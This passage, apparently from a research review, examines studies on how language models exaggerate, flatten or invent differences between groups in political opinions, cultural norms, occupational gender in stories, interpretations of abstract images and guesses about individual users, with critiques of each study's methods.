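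*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) supports the result on politics. It found that models predicted larger differences between Republicans and Democrats than surveys show or people predict. The models generally got the direction right, so they were exaggerating real differences.

Models can also make groups look too similar. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 scenarios, each an everyday behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in a particular setting. More than 25,000 people had rated the same scenarios. The standard deviation across societies was only 43 to 49 percent as large in the models' estimates as in people's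 ratings. The researchers found this first in GPT-5 and then correctly predicted it for the other three models.

The conflict with Chen and colleagues' findings is smaller than it looks. Asking for one person's answer encourages a model to give the typical answer for that person's group, whereas asking for a society's average lets it guess close to the average for all societies with little risk of a large error. The topics also differ, and everyday manners probably attract less written argument about group differences than American politics does.

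Nor does too little variation overall mean that each difference a model states is too small. The correlation between the estimates and the survey across societies averaged only 0.23 to 0.33. For GPT-5 it was 0.27, and its estimates varied 0.49 times as much as the survey averages. The average real difference behind each point of difference in GPT-5's estimates is therefore roughly:

0.27 / 0.49 = 0.55 points

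This is approximate because both figures are averages over the 150 scenarios. When GPT-5's estimates for two societies are one point apart, the survey results are on average about half a point apart in the same direction. GPT-5 understated how much societies differ overall but overstated many of the specific differences it described.

The models were much better at identifying which societies object to kissing and flirting than which object to talking. Their errors were also somewhat smaller for more developed societies. In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for moral values in 48 nations. Models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped the others, especially those in the Middle East.

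Models tend to be most accurate for whole populations. When Chen and colleagues asked models for probabilities, the overall share of each answer to the American questions came close to the real share. But *Population Fidelity* (2026) warns that this accuracy can be misleading. In 157 of 164 tests, the models were no more accurate than a method that predicted the survey average for everyone, regardless of group.

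### Women in stories about work

Employment statistics allow a similar check on the characters that models invent. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) examined stories about 106 occupations. Women made up more than 80 percent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did in only five. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found that models over-represented women among both nurses and engineers, compared with the American workforce. A single label such as "gender bias" therefore covers opposite errors, because over-representing women exaggerates a real difference in nursing but shrinks or even reverses one in engineering.

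In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) looked for the source of occupational gender bias by testing OLMo 3 7B at four stages of training. The developers of this open model released its pre-trained version, three successively tuned versions and the training data. The pre-trained version already over-represented women in nearly all of 84 occupations. In a closer study of 15 of them, each stage of tuning further increased the odds of a female character, which ended at 3.14 times those of the pre-trained version. If half of the pre-trained model's characters in a job were women, about 76 percent would be women after tuning.

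The increase in women doesn't seem to be copied from the tuning text. In the examples used for the first stage, most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men, and female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7 percent overall. The researchers did not examine the data for the later stages in this way. Tuning raised the number of women but did not remove the model's stereotypes of jobs as "male" or "female".

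The pre-trained version is hard to compare with the first tuned one because the pre-trained model was prompted to continue a first-person description, while the tuned versions were instructed to write a story. The tuned versions are easier to compare with each other, and the odds rose by about 36 percent from the first to the last.

### What groups see in abstract pictures

Models are trained on a great deal of text about politics and jobs, so their errors on those topics may come from that text. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) tried to rule out this source of error by using eight abstract artworks and four Rorschach inkblots, which have no settled meaning.

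Three hundred people looked at four of the images and named three objects, three concepts and a feeling that each image brought to mind. For each of five pairs of groups, another 300 people predicted how members of both groups would respond. Two instruction-tuned models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B, did both tasks. For the first task, the prompt assigned the models an identity, such as "You are a Republican".

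To measure how different the groups' answers were, Zhao and colleagues gave each set of words to a language model and asked which of the two groups the words probably came from. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the percentage that GPT-4o mini classified correctly, with results for respondents' own interpretations to the left of each arrow and results for predictions about groups to the right.

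| Groups | People | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 49.3 → 65.0 | 50.5 → 90.4 | 64.0 → 79.3 |
| Women and men | 53.8 → 74.8 | 50.9 → 84.9 | 59.9 → 90.4 |
| Extroverts and introverts | 60.0 → 77.1 | 77.3 → 99.9 | 80.9 → 97.2 |
| City and country people | 50.8 → 74.9 | 55.6 → 95.4 | 72.9 → 95.0 |
| Morning and night people | 51.9 → 78.2 | 64.7 → 97.0 | 65.0 → 85.7 |

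Llama also served as a classifier. Across both classifiers, accuracy was 46 to 60 percent for people's own interpretations, 57 to 79 percent for people's predictions, and 71 to 99.9 percent for the models' predictions.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that people exaggerate group differences, while models show "stereotype hallucination", which this report calls invention. The model describes sharp differences between groups that match neither how real members respond nor how the model itself answers when it plays a member.

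They also measured how varied the answers within each group were, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that are word i. H is 0 bits if everyone in a group gives the same word and 3 bits if they divide evenly among eight words. People's answers had higher entropy than the models' in every comparison, both for their own interpretations and for their predictions. Raising the temperature did not close the gap.

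This lack of variety makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret, because the researchers compared hundreds of different people with one model answering the same prompt 80 times. If a model always answers "barn" for country people and "skyscraper" for city people, a classifier will be right every time, even if the model assigns "barn" only a slightly higher probability for country people. Near-perfect accuracy can therefore come from repetitive answers as well as from the model representing the groups as very different, much as single answers inflated the survey results.

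The language models used as classifiers were never trained on the real groups' answers, so they could only apply stereotypes of what Republicans or night people would say. High accuracy means the answers fit those stereotypes. Accuracy near 50 percent on people's own answers means those answers don't fit the stereotypes, but the groups might still differ in other ways. A classifier trained on some people's answers and tested on others' would have been a better check.

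The distinction between exaggerating and inventing differences is also less clear than it sounds. For city and country people, the classifier found almost no difference in real interpretations (50.8 percent) but a clear one in people's predictions (74.9 percent). By this measure, people also invented a difference, though a smaller one than the models did. The case for treating people and models differently rests mainly on maps of the answers' meanings, in which people's predictions stayed near real interpretations and the models' predictions did not. Those maps reduce the answers to two dimensions, which discards much of the information.

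Before the prediction task, the researchers falsely told people that studies had found significant differences between the groups, which encouraged them to predict differences. According to the study, the models received the same prompts, so their predictions may reflect this claim as well as their own stereotypes.

Zhao and colleagues put a person's answers to three images into GPT-4o mini's prompt and asked it to predict that person's answer to a fourth. They call this fine-tuning, although they did not retrain the model, and say that the models still hallucinated stereotypes afterwards. The predictions were more varied than before but still less varied than people's real answers. They also showed almost no difference between groups, which matches the human pattern. The researchers never repeated the group prediction task with this extra information, so the experiment can't show whether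 it would reduce the invented differences.

Both models date from 2024 and were small even then. The result is good evidence that they produced stereotyped predictions without any real pattern to base them on, but nobody appears to have run the test on a leading model from 2026.

### Guesses about individual users

Chat models that remember their users have many opportunities to apply generalisations about groups to individuals. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and set them six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. If the user was a software engineer who went rock climbing and owned a cat, a model might describe the apartment as modern and minimalist.

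Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, classified 143,616 claims from the responses. It counted a claim as unsupported if it relied on a stereotype or had no basis at all in the three facts. On average, 10.5 percent of a model's claims were stereotypes and 31.1 percent were fabrications, for a total of 41.6 percent. The total ranged from 35.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7 percent for Qwen3-8B. One person checked 400 classifications and agreed with 90 percent of them.

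The 150 invented users included 50 who fitted common stereotypes, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and 50 who defied them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. Unsupported claims made up 44.8 percent of all claims for the stereotypical users and 37.0 percent for those who defied stereotypes. The share was higher for the stereotypical users in all 12 models.

The comparison counts stereotypes and fabrications together, and fabrications are three times as common, so it doesn't show that stereotypes cause the extra claims. Unusual facts may give a model more to write about, as when a teacher's powerlifting suggests an obvious gift. Or they may act like a stated exception and indicate that the model's usual assumptions don't apply.

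The benchmark tests whether claims are supported by the evidence the models were given, so a claim counted as unsupported even if it matched the user's full profile, which the models could not see. The benchmark doesn't compare claims with real rates, such as the share of software engineers who live in minimalist apartments, so it can't separate a reasonable guess about a group from an exaggerated one. It does detect when a model states a guess as a fact about one person.

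Some of the tasks almost require models to add details beyond the three facts they are given. A recommendation letter has to mention achievements, and 40.4 percent of the claims in the letters were fabrications, compared with 7.8 percent that were stereotypes. Apartment descriptions had the highest share of stereotypes, at 19.8 percent. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the inferences incorrect.
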